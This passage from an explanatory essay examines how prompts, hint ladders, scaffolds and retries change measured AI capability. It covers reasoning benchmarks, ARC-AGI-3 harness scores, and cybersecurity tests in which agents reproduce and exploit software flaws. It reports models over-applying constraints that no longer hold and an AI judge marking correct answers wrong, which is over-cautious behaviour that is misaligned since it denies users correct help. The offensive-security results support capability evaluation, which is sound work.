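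GPT-5.4's case is less clear because it improved on both kinds of question on HOB. The two benchmarks differ in their pairs, answer format and scoring, and Li and colleagues say they cannot attribute the disagreement to any one of these differences.

GPT-5.4 had room to improve, but the prompts barely helped. It missed the constraint in 8.4% of trials, and no prompt lowered that rate by more than 0.4 percentage points. All the misses were on presence constraints.

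### A grader that enforces the missing constraint

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* reports that similar prompts severely reduced accuracy on questions with the constraint removed, because models applied the constraint anyway. The two papers' results on this differ so widely that they can't both be measuring the same thing. The table gives the fall in accuracy on these questions, in percentage points.

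| Model | Step by step, Li, Krishnan and Padman | Step by step, CORE-100 | Listing conditions, Li, Krishnan and Padman | Listing conditions, CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 1 | 35 | −3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 57 | 1 | 53 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64 | −1 | 54 | −1 |

On CORE-100, the models chose option A or B, and a simple program read the choice. Li, Krishnan and Padman had another language model, Qwen3-32B, judge every answer with a grading prompt from the earlier version of *The Model Says Walk*.

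The current version of that paper shows how such a judge can fail. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correct grades they knew. When the judge saw only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it graded all 480 correctly. When it also saw the constraint from the original scenario, it still graded every answer correctly where that constraint applied, but where the constraint had been removed, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. For instance, when told that a drive-through requires a vehicle, the judge enforced this requirement where it no longer applied.

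Li, Krishnan and Padman's judge may not have had this fault. When the researchers removed the constraint from an HOB question, they told the judge there was none, but the later paper doesn't say what its judge saw. With no special prompt, the 14 models scored between 50% and 87% on questions with the constraint removed, which would be impossible if the judge had rejected nearly every correct answer. These baseline scores are probably usable but rough, since two people who regraded HOB answers agreed with the judge on only 87% and 75% of those questions.

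The scores with special prompts look much less trustworthy. So do those from another experiment, in which Li, Krishnan and Padman gave four models different allowances of reasoning. DeepSeek R1 has no such setting, and the paper says that the requested allowance had no effect on it. Yet its accuracy on the removed questions was 76% in the baseline and between 17% and 20% in this experiment. Something other than the allowance must have changed, and a judge that was told the original constraint would produce just this pattern. (The same table lists an accuracy of −0.02 for Claude Opus 4.6, which is impossible.)

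The paper's claim that every prompt makes models over-cautious therefore deserves little weight until someone regrades the answers. Its division of models into those that over-apply constraints and those that miss them is also questionable. The paper classes GPT-5.4 as balanced, but on CORE-100 the model over-applied constraints in 31% of trials and missed them in 8%. The comparisons between the hint and the filler are more reliable, because the constraint applies in both versions. The probes and patching did not involve the judge.

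### A reasoning format in a short prompt and a long one

Jo found a prompt that got Sonnet 4.5 to answer the car-wash question correctly. It used STAR, a job-interview format, to have the model describe the situation, task, action and result in that order. With a role description and STAR, the model recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials, compared with none of 20 with the role description alone. Adding the facts about the owner and her car raised this to 19, and adding background about a recent road trip raised it to 20.

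STAR supplied no facts, yet it helped far more than the facts about the car did. Jo attributes this to the model having to write down the task before it chooses an action. In all 17 successes, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures, as getting the person there. Once the model has written that the car must be there, it generates the rest of its answer from text that includes the constraint. The wording of the task could also be a sign that the model was already likely to answer correctly, since Jo did not vary the wording independently.

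Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested whether STAR still works inside InterviewMate, a real product that coaches people during job interviews. InterviewMate's prompt has more than 60 lines of instructions, including the same four STAR steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 trials with the original ten-line prompt, and in all 100 when Jo repeated the test. With InterviewMate's prompt, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 (30%) with another.

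Someone who tested only the product would have scored the model at 0% or 30% on a question it could answer every time. The elicitation gap is at least 70 points, even though both prompts contain the method meant to close it.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its answer before its reasoning. In one separate trial, the model first answered "Walk", then worked through STAR, noticed that the car had to be there, and recommended driving. This shows that the order can matter, but the trial doesn't seem typical. In the 20 trials where the model always failed, none of the answers mentioned the constraint, so the reasoning had missed it too.

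The long prompt also differs from the short one in many other ways. It has the model play a job candidate, asks for most answers in 30 to 60 words, and surrounds STAR with rules about quoting figures. Jo did not test the long prompt without the answer-first instructions, so we can't tell which of the differences lowered performance. Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the 100% may be partly due to the newer model.

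Neither study includes a version of the question in which walking is right. Naming the task could have made the model take the car into account, or just more inclined to recommend driving for any errand. Asking about the gift card with the same prompts would be an easy way to find out which.

If the order of answer and reasoning matters, it may also help explain why prompts did so little on CORE-100. The format put the choice of A or B on the first line, so a model that did no reasoning beforehand had to choose before it could list any conditions. Only DeepSeek R1, which always reasons before it answers, improved reliably. But GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first, and the same prompt lowered its selectivity by 0.06.

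## Hints of increasing strength in capability tests

Jo's follow-up question about the car wash was a strong hint, and a weaker one might have been enough. A tester can find out by starting with no help and adding a little more each time the model fails. This series of cues is a hint ladder. For the program that puts a February date on January's invoices, the ladder might have five rungs.

| Rung | What the tester adds | What a first success here suggests |
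|---|---|---|
| No cue | Nothing beyond the program and the complaint | The model can do the whole task under these conditions |
| General nudge | "Check your work carefully" | It already had the knowledge it needed, because the nudge contains nothing about the task |
| Relevance hint | "Something you know about JavaScript's dates matters here" | It had stored the rule about months and could apply it, but did not do so unprompted |
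| Partial plan | "Find where the program sets the month and compare that number with how JavaScript counts months" | It can carry out the steps, but perhaps not choose them |
| Solved step | "JavaScript counts January as month 0" | It can do the rest of the repair, but may never have stored the rule |

The last two rungs are content hints.

A success that follows a hint may be due to luck. Suppose the model repairs the program one time in ten, whatever the prompt. If the tester tries each of the five rungs once, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. In 31% of cases, the model fails without a hint and then succeeds at a later rung, so a hint appears to have helped. The tester can guard against this by running each rung many times and allowing as many attempts without help as with it. Each attempt also needs a new session so that earlier hints are no longer in the model's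 context.

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses hints of increasing strength to train models in mathematics. The model gets no hints for the first 15% of training, because many early failures come from unfamiliar answer formats or from skills it soon picks up by itself. If it still fails a problem after that, it gets the key concept, then an outline of a plan, then a calculation step, until it succeeds. It then learns from that success. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 50.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks after this training, compared with 45.2% after similar training without hints. The gain shows that hints can help a model learn, but it doesn't measure what the model could do before training.

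### The amount of help as a score

Psychologists used hint ladders on children long before anyone used them on language models. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that a test should record what a child can do with help as well as alone. He described two ten-year-olds who both perform like eight-year-olds by themselves. With help, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, and the other only problems meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called this gap between unaided and aided performance the zone of proximal development.

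The American psychologists Ann Brown and Joseph Campione later turned this idea into a testing procedure called graduated prompting. The tester gives hints in a fixed order, from general to specific, until the child solves the problem. The score is the number of hints the child needed.

Brown and Campione wanted to know how readily a child would learn, so they also counted the hints children needed on later, related problems. That second count doesn't carry over well to language models, which usually keep nothing from one test session to the next. For a model, the number of hints measures how much of the current task the tester had to supply. It also depends on the sequence of hints, so a tester who starts with three vague ones will record a higher number than one who starts with a plan, even if the model is the same.

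### Guided and unguided runs in cybersecurity

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) tested eight models on 40 tasks from hacking competitions. In unguided runs, the model received only the task. In guided runs, it first answered questions about intermediate steps, with the original task as the final question.

Guidance made little difference overall. With one attempt per task, the eight models together solved 31 of 320 tasks without guidance and 35 with it. Four models improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. The largest change was for Llama 3.1 405B, which went from three tasks to six. With numbers this small, most of the changes could be luck. The models did solve some harder tasks with guidance. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but with guidance GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes.

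The two kinds of run also had different action limits. An unguided model could take 15 actions per task, while a guided one could take five per question, so a task with five questions allowed 25. Some questions also revealed the answers to earlier ones. In one example, a question asks which file contains a flaw, and the next question names the file. GPT-4o got the first question wrong and the second right. This may be one reason why OpenAI's o1-preview answered 47% of the intermediate questions but solved only 10% of the tasks, with or without guidance.

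These models are now old, and later benchmarks vary the information the model receives instead of asking it questions. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) tests whether AI agents (models that can run commands and see the results) can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software. At level 0, the agent gets only the program's code. Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, level 2 adds a record of the crash it causes, and level 3 adds the developers' fix. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, and did better still at levels 2 and 3.

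Some of the gain from the description may come from telling the agent which flaw counts, because an agent at level 0 could find a different, equally real flaw and get no credit.

The description might also act as a reminder of something in the training data. For the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the description raised the number of successes only from 5 to 8, a gain of about 2 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the older flaws. But these numbers are too small to show much, and Wang and colleagues found no reliable difference between older and newer flaws for any of the four models they checked.

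*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap between finding a flaw and exploiting one that the tester has pointed out. OpenAI's Codex agent with the o3 model succeeded on 12.5% of 40 cases when it had to find a flaw itself, and on 47.5% when it received the details of a specific flaw. The researchers expected tests that give agents a lot of information to become too easy as agents improved, making tests that give little information more useful.

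The best score on CyberGym's level 1 was 22% in the original paper, but depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that the level no longer distinguishes the best systems and that some of the remaining failures come from faults in the test. depthfirst is a security company with its own system to promote, so the claim needs independent support.

The most detailed recent results come from *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tested six systems on 110 flaws in web applications and on eight simulated company networks. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 16.1% of the web tasks when given only the application's address and 33.0% when given more concrete hints. On the networks, its success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3%.

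In the web applications, the systems seem to have missed flaws because they didn't find the right page. Telling them which pages had flaws raised success by up to 22 points. Liu and colleagues also counted how many interactions it took to reach each flaw from the starting page. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away but only 11% of those six away.

However, GPT-5.5 could achieve much of the same gain by trying again. Over three runs without hints, it solved 28.2% of the web tasks and 43.9% of the network tasks at least once. Three runs cost about three times as much, and the model may not have solved the same tasks as it did with hints. Even so, it could probably have solved many of the extra tasks without help, so the rise from 16.1% to 33.0% could easily mislead someone who saw only those two figures.

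A similar hint about location made less difference when the task was to repair a flaw. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, had three coding agents repair flaws with and without the code change that had introduced them. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 88% of trials with this information and 82% without it, and GPT-5.4 in 88% and 86%. (The numbers of trials differed, so the two conditions may not have covered the same flaws.)

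All these benchmarks skip weaker hints and go straight from no help to information about the answer. We therefore don't know whether GPT-5.5 needed to be told which pages had flaws, or whether an instruction to explore every page would have been enough.

### Supplying solved steps

A more capable model can automatically write the stronger hints in a series. In *STaD* (2026), An, Kadhe and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B split reasoning problems into steps, solve each step, and rewrite each problem into versions with progressively more of the steps already done. They kept only the problems for which GPT-OSS-120B could answer every rewritten version correctly.

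In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out her daily earnings. Suppose it gets this wrong. The next version of the problem includes the first step, that she uses seven eggs, and the model still fails. The version after that adds the second step, that she has nine left to sell, and the model correctly answers $18. Its score on this problem is $k = 2$. As in graduated prompting, the score measures the help needed, with $k$ being the smallest number of supplied steps that leads to a correct answer.

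An and colleagues tested six small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Without help, they solved 18–46% of problems about dates and times, 25–46% of hard mathematics problems, and 78–94% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Help raised scores on all three sets, but least on GSM8K, where there was little room for improvement. Granite-3.3-8B solved 470 of the 1,448 date and time problems without help. A later check used another 616 that it had solved only with help. If those were all the problems it solved only with help, its score rose from 32% to 75%.

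The amount of help needed varied widely between models and problem types. The table shows 65 time problems about meeting slots and 61 about durations.

| Problem type and model | Solved alone | Solved with help | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting possible meeting slots, Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 89% | 5% |
| Counting possible meeting slots, Granite-3.3-2B | 2% | 74% | 25% |
| Converting and combining durations, Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 33% | 0% |
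| Converting and combining durations, Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 31% | 59% |

Results like these can help show where a model fails. To count meeting slots, a solver has to find when both people are free and then count the slots in that period. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 22% of the time when the tester supplied the free periods and 44% when the tester also supplied counting steps, so finding the free periods was not its only difficulty. When Claude Opus 4.6 split the problems instead, an average of 3.7 of each model's five most common sticking points stayed the same, which suggests that the sticking points don't depend entirely on which model does the splitting.

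The "never solved" column is less reliable. An and colleagues call these problems intractable because the models failed even when given every step but the last. But in both problem types, the last step was to write the answer in JSON. Llama-3.2-3B did this correctly only 38% of the time when tested on that step alone, so many of its failures may have come from trouble with JSON rather than with durations.

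Their scoring rule also makes help look more effective than it is. A problem counts as solved with help if the model answers any of the rewritten versions correctly, even if it then fails with more help. The model gets one attempt at the original question and, if the problem has five steps, four more attempts with help. Some of the successes with help may therefore be luck, as in the invoice example.

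An and colleagues tested whether the supplied values mattered by replacing them with uninformative placeholders on time problems that three models had failed alone and solved with help. Accuracy fell from 100%, which this selection of problems guaranteed, to an average of about 12%. This suggests that new wording alone was enough for about one problem in eight, with only one attempt at each.

If the help mostly stops working once the tester removes the leaked information, then that information was most of what helped. The drop is therefore evidence against An and colleagues' interpretation that the effect of help is distinct from leaked information.

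The check may also be too strict, because a rewritten question can lose the original numbers. If "she eats three and bakes with four" becomes "she uses seven", replacing the seven with a placeholder makes the question unanswerable. A fairer version would keep the original question and add a neutral sentence of similar length, like the one about the couch's fabric cover.

The supplied steps still help show where a model goes wrong. A model that answers $18 once it is told that nine eggs are left can multiply nine by two, so its mistake must have come earlier. But the tester did the earlier arithmetic for it, so not all of the gain from 32% to 75% counts as latent ability.

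### Revealing an ability or giving the answer

One way to tell whether a hint gives too much away is to ask whether someone who did not know the answer could have written it. Anyone can write "Let's think step by step" without having solved the problem, but writing that nine eggs are left requires doing the subtraction. Gick and Holyoak's hint that one of the stories would help is a less clear case. It did not mention armies or tumours, but its writer had to know that one of the stories matched the problem.

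Even very abstract hints can fail this test. In Scaf-GRPO, the most abstract hint only names a concept, but Zhang and colleagues had another model write the hints from correct solutions. Choosing the right concept may be most of the difficulty in a hard mathematics problem. Testers could avoid this by having someone write the hints from the question alone.

Another test is to give the same hint to a weaker model. If a model that clearly lacks the ability also succeeds, the hint probably supplied most of the solution. In a related check, An and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the intermediate steps and their answers but not the original question. It still found the final answer for 99% of the time problems, 99% of the hard mathematics problems and 88% of the GSM8K problems. They wanted to show that the steps were complete, but the result also shows how little the strongest hint left to solve.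 A weak model would have tested the hints better, since Opus 4.6 is far stronger than the six models they were studying.

A hint that works unchanged across many tasks is also less likely to contain the answer to any of them. The step-by-step phrase helped with several kinds of problem, while the number of eggs left helps with only one. A hint such as "The flaw is on this page" only looks general, because the tester has to fill in the page from the answer key for each web application. Some tasks should also be ones where the hint ought to change nothing, for the same reason the gift-card question was useful.

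The remaining test is whether a real user would supply the hint. In *CyberGym*, that depends on who the user is. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) treats level 1 as the most realistic, because a developer often has only the code and a bug report. It treats levels 2 and 3 as leaking part of the solution. Wang and colleagues consider level 3 realistic too, because attackers study published fixes before everyone has installed them.

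| Hint | Could someone without the answer write it? | Does it work across tasks unchanged? | Would a real user supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | Yes | Often | Yes |
| One of the stories will help | No | Only where a story matches | Rarely |
| A description of the flaw | No | No | Often |
| The page with the flaw | No | No | Rarely |
| The answers to earlier steps | No | No | Rarely |

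A description of a flaw fails two of these tests and passes the third, because the tests measure different things. As with tools, if an agent succeeds using information that attackers would also have, its success is evidence of what attackers could do with the model, but only weak evidence that the agent could have found the flaw by itself.

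## Prompts, tools and working loops around the model

A scaffold can greatly raise a model's score without giving it any information about the task. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of puzzle games, 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. Neither scaffold contained hints about the games. They differed mainly in how much of its earlier work the model could use when choosing its next move.

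Suppose a model has to fix a program that puts a February date on January's invoices. If the model gets only the program's text, it has to predict what the program will print. If the scaffold includes a tool for running programs, the model can run it and see the output. A loop returns that output to the model, which sees the wrong date and makes another change. The scaffold also determines which earlier results the model keeps, how many attempts it gets and how many tokens (short pieces of text) it may use.

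| Part of the scaffold | Failure it can remove | What a gain is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answer format | The model misunderstands the request, or the grader can't read a correct answer | Usually a latent ability |
| Tools | The model can't run code, open files or look things up | What the model and its tools can do together |
| Memory and context management | The model loses what it has already worked out | A latent ability, if the model wrote the notes itself |
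| Feedback loop | The model doesn't find out that an action failed | An ability to correct mistakes, given outside information |
| Retries and selection | One attempt goes badly by chance | An ability the model shows some of the time, plus whatever picks out the right answer |
| Token budget | The model has to stop before it finishes | A latent ability, at a higher cost |

The last column depends on what the scaffold contains. In *ARC-AGI Arcade*, Agno, which makes software for building agents, had the small model Gemini 3.7 Flash play ARC Prize's games. The model scored 37.33 by itself and 96.42 with notes from GPT-5.6, a stronger model that had already learned the games. Those notes work like a content hint. If Gemini had written them during its own play, the same gain would be good evidence of a latent ability.

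### Instructions and answer format

HELM is a widely used collection of benchmarks from Stanford University. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) re-ran it with six models and five prompting methods. HELM's own prompt gave the model no worked examples and did not ask for reasoning. One alternative asked the model to reason step by step, and two used automatic optimisers from DSPy, a toolkit for building prompts. The simpler optimiser, BFRS, has the model answer training questions, turns its successful answers into worked examples, and keeps the set of examples that does best on separate validation questions. The other, MIPROv2, also searches for better instructions.

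With all questions and models pooled, each of these three methods beat HELM's prompt by a statistically significant margin. Neither optimiser had access to the test questions, so the gains don't come from leaked answers. But BFRS was given at least 50 labelled examples, and MIPROv2 at least 200 on nearly every benchmark. These examples may have taught the models a technique as well as the format. The step-by-step prompt needed no labels, so its gain is better evidence that the models could already do more than HELM recorded.

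A pooled result like this can hide a lot of variation, though. With enough questions, even a small average gain is statistically significant, and some benchmarks may still show no gain.

Wording can also change how an answer looks without improving it. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in two styles, one like an exam that asks students to show their work and one like a terse request from a user. The exam style made the model's reasoning longer, often by hundreds of characters, but its effect on accuracy was small or inconsistent. On code repair tasks, the model more often put its answer in the required format, but the repairs were no better, so a grader that checked only the format would have recorded an improvement.

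The study covers one small model, but it shows why an evaluator who tries many prompts should score format and substance separately. A better prompt can raise the score by letting the grader read answers that were already correct, which means the original score was too low. If the prompt only makes wrong answers neater, the higher score is a grading error.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark behind the two Astra scores, players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and goal of each game. A model that finishes a level in $a$ moves, when the human baseline is $h$, earns roughly $(h/a)^2$ for that level, so taking twice as many moves as the baseline earns 25%. A score of 62.7% could therefore mean that Astra left many levels unfinished, or that it finished all of them with about 26% more moves than the baseline.

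ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

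ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
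| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

Each headline score is the best result for its harness, so the two come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the scores differ by 36 to 81 points.

OpenAI had already found that memory was a problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

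OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found an even larger difference on non-public games, which makes OpenAI's explanation much more credible.

But preserved reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain. With effort set to none, Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction or some other difference in how the harness handles the conversation must have contributed. A run with only one feature turned on would show how much each matters, but neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports a score for such a run.

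The gain looks like a latent ability when judged by the same tests as hints. Someone who knew nothing about the games could have turned on both features, which work unchanged across all the games and are available to any developer. The harness adds storage, but everything it stores comes from the game or from Astra itself. People taking the same test remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so preserving the model's reasoning makes its conditions more like theirs.

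### The dispute over which score to use

OpenAI argues that a test should match how people use its models. It trains the models to keep their private reasoning during a task and runs them that way in its own products, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests a condition that ChatGPT users never encounter.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness. It uses the Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize's testing policy now allows it to report both results, each labelled with its harness.

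François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had made a similar distinction in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every API user. He admitted that this could make comparisons between companies less equal, but thought it acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

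Much of the confusion came from comparing scores across harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW argues that the 99.9% was achieved by an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. It grants, however, that the harness uses documented features that any developer can call.

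The 99.9% score is the better figure for a claim about what Astra can do, because a user can get it with ordinary settings. A claim that Astra is better than Sol should compare Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, or use scores for both models in the Provider Adapter on the same games. In the notation for elicitation gaps, the first claim is about $A^{*}$ and the second compares $A(c)$ for a fixed $c$. Neither of Astra's scores shows that it has human-level general intelligence, and ARC Prize says it does not claim this.

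Chollet has good reason to rule out harnesses made for the benchmark. Before the benchmark's release, researchers built harnesses while looking at three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness. Help that works on one game but not another probably contains part of the solution to the first. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an extreme case, a harness with as much human intelligence as possible built into it, which scored 95.3% on the public games.

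The claims about Claude Opus 5 are harder to judge. Its official score is 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims 99.95% for the same model with the team's own agent software, and TNW says Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. These results matter if the software contains no information about the games, but scores on public games are not directly comparable with official ones. Sol, for instance, got 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official set with much the same harness.

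### Retries and recognising the right answer

A scaffold can also have the model attempt a task several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that repairs the invoices one time in ten would have a 65% chance ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) of repairing them at least once in ten attempts.

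The formula applies to one task at a time, so using a benchmark's average score for $p$ can be badly misleading. Suppose a model averages 10%. If it has a 10% chance on every task, ten attempts raise its expected score to 65%. If it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never the rest, its score stays at 10% after ten attempts.

Real models fall between these cases. If GPT-5.5 had had a 16.1% chance of solving each web task in AgentCyberRange, it would have solved about 41% of them at least once in its three runs without hints, but it solved only 28.2%. Its successes must have been concentrated on some tasks, so each further run would probably solve fewer new ones.

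Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is right, but a right answer is useful only to someone who can recognise it. If one in ten answers is right, a user who can't check them and picks one at random will be right 10% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

An imperfect check gives a result in between. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts 10% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. Each attempt produces an accepted correct answer with probability 0.10 and an accepted wrong one with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, so an accepted answer is correct $0.10/0.19$, or 53%, of the time. With ten attempts, the user gets a correct answer 46% of the time, compared with 65% for a perfect checker, and more attempts cannot raise this above 53%.

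If there is no checker, a scaffold can take the most common answer across attempts. This works when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one, even if it comes up less than half the time. But if the model gives the right answer in 10% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 30%, this method almost always picks the wrong one.

Whether retries belong in a capability estimate depends on the task. Someone who wants a working exploit for a copy of some software can usually test each attempt by running it. Someone planning a laboratory procedure may need weeks to learn whether it works, and a failed attack on a monitored network may alert its owner. When METR (2024) looked for published agents to test, it found that some, including Reflexion and Language Agent Tree Search, assumed that the agent could submit several answers and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks did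 not allow.

Such agents also differ from simple retries because the model can learn why its last attempt failed. The attempts are then no longer independent, so the formula for pass@k doesn't apply. The model could do better than the formula predicts if it uses the feedback well, or worse if it keeps returning to the same bad idea.

### Token budgets and reasoning effort

A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a task gets the same score as one that could not have completed it with any budget. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by plotting the score against the token budget. If the score levels off well before the limit, more tokens would probably add little under that scaffold. If it is still rising at the limit, the result reflects the budget as much as the model's ability.

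In ARC Prize's tests of Astra, the value of extra reasoning depended heavily on the harness. Going from no reasoning effort to the maximum added 27.5 points with the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter, where the score with no reasoning effort was already 96.7%. Astra needed hardly any reasoning to play these games well when the Provider Adapter gave it better memory, but an evaluator who knew only the Standard results would conclude that it needed a lot.

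With the Standard harness, the maximum reasoning setting cost about half as much in total as no reasoning effort. This is probably because a model that thinks longer about each move wastes fewer moves, and each move adds to the cost.

The pattern isn't entirely regular. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, half its score with no effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each result, so this difference could be chance or a real effect. The small differences within the Provider Adapter column could also be either. Picking the highest of six such scores slightly favours the luckiest run.

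Budgets also limit what an evaluator can try. ARC Prize's policy caps a run on the official games at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000. If ARC Prize had enforced the limit, it would presumably have had to stop those runs early or test fewer games, and some of the scores could have been much lower.

Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result, though. On the community leaderboard, DreamTeam, a harness in which six agents with fixed roles work together, cost $18,000 and scored 38.1% on the public games. Another entry reported 63.1% for $4,788. These scores are self-reported and the entries differ in many ways, but readers can learn little from a reported budget unless the scaffold is reported with it.

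### Comparisons that found little difference

In most of the examples so far, the scaffold made a large difference. Comparing them with cases where it did not is easier with a common unit, because a five-point gain can be small on one benchmark and large on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain. If a better prompt raises a score from 40% to 50%, and the old prompt would reach 50% only with a model trained on five times as much computation, the better prompt's compute-equivalent gain is five.

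In a 2024 study, METR made a similar comparison by combining several scaffolds with different versions of GPT-4, from the raw model before any further training to OpenAI's June 2023 update. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model, which would have made the effect of further training hard to isolate. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *METR measures post-training enhancements on GPT-4*, OpenAI's further training raised the agents' performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's own changes to the prompts and tools produced smaller gains, which were not statistically significant.

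This is evidence that once a developer has trained a model competently, outsiders may find it hard to improve its performance much with a better scaffold. However, the models are long out of date, and the study could have missed a small but useful gain.

METR returned to the question with two much stronger models in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which compared its default scaffolds with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. The comparison used time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes about half the time. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is a minimal loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. The other, Triframe, adds an advisor that the model consults before every action. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 outperformed METR's defaults.

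Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to make their coding agents work well, so if commercial engineering had been bringing out a lot of extra ability, it should have appeared in this test. But the test covered only two models and one kind of task, and METR was checking its own scaffolds.

Not everyone in a later online discussion, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, was convinced. One participant said people generally thought that OpenAI's models do better in Codex than elsewhere, and another replied that METR had looked for such a difference and found no significant one. METR's confidence intervals are wide, which would weaken this reply if it meant that METR could not detect a difference between scaffolds. A defender of METR's method in the same discussion attributes most of that width to uncertainty about the set of tasks. Two scaffolds that attempt the same tasks share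 much of that uncertainty, so METR can compare them more precisely than it can measure either one, though it could still have missed a modest advantage for Codex.

Elaborate scaffolds have also failed to help on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to the benchmark's games and gave it memory and code execution, but it scored only 5.2% on the public games. ARC Prize (2026) also reports that a prize-winning entry in a competition for the benchmark had its best run with all its extra machinery switched off. Evidently, a scaffold with memory, tools and a loop can still add little to the score if the model can't use them well or if they don't address what limits it.

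### Do evaluators' scaffolds lag behind commercial ones?

METR's 2026 comparison is relevant to a 2025 forum discussion in which one side argued that AI companies release new models faster than anyone can find out what the existing ones can do, so every safety test underestimates the models. That side used METR as an example because building coding agents is not its business, while the companies behind Cursor and Claude Code have put far more work into theirs. If those companies' scaffolds bring out more ability than METR's do, a reassuring result from METR may be wrong.

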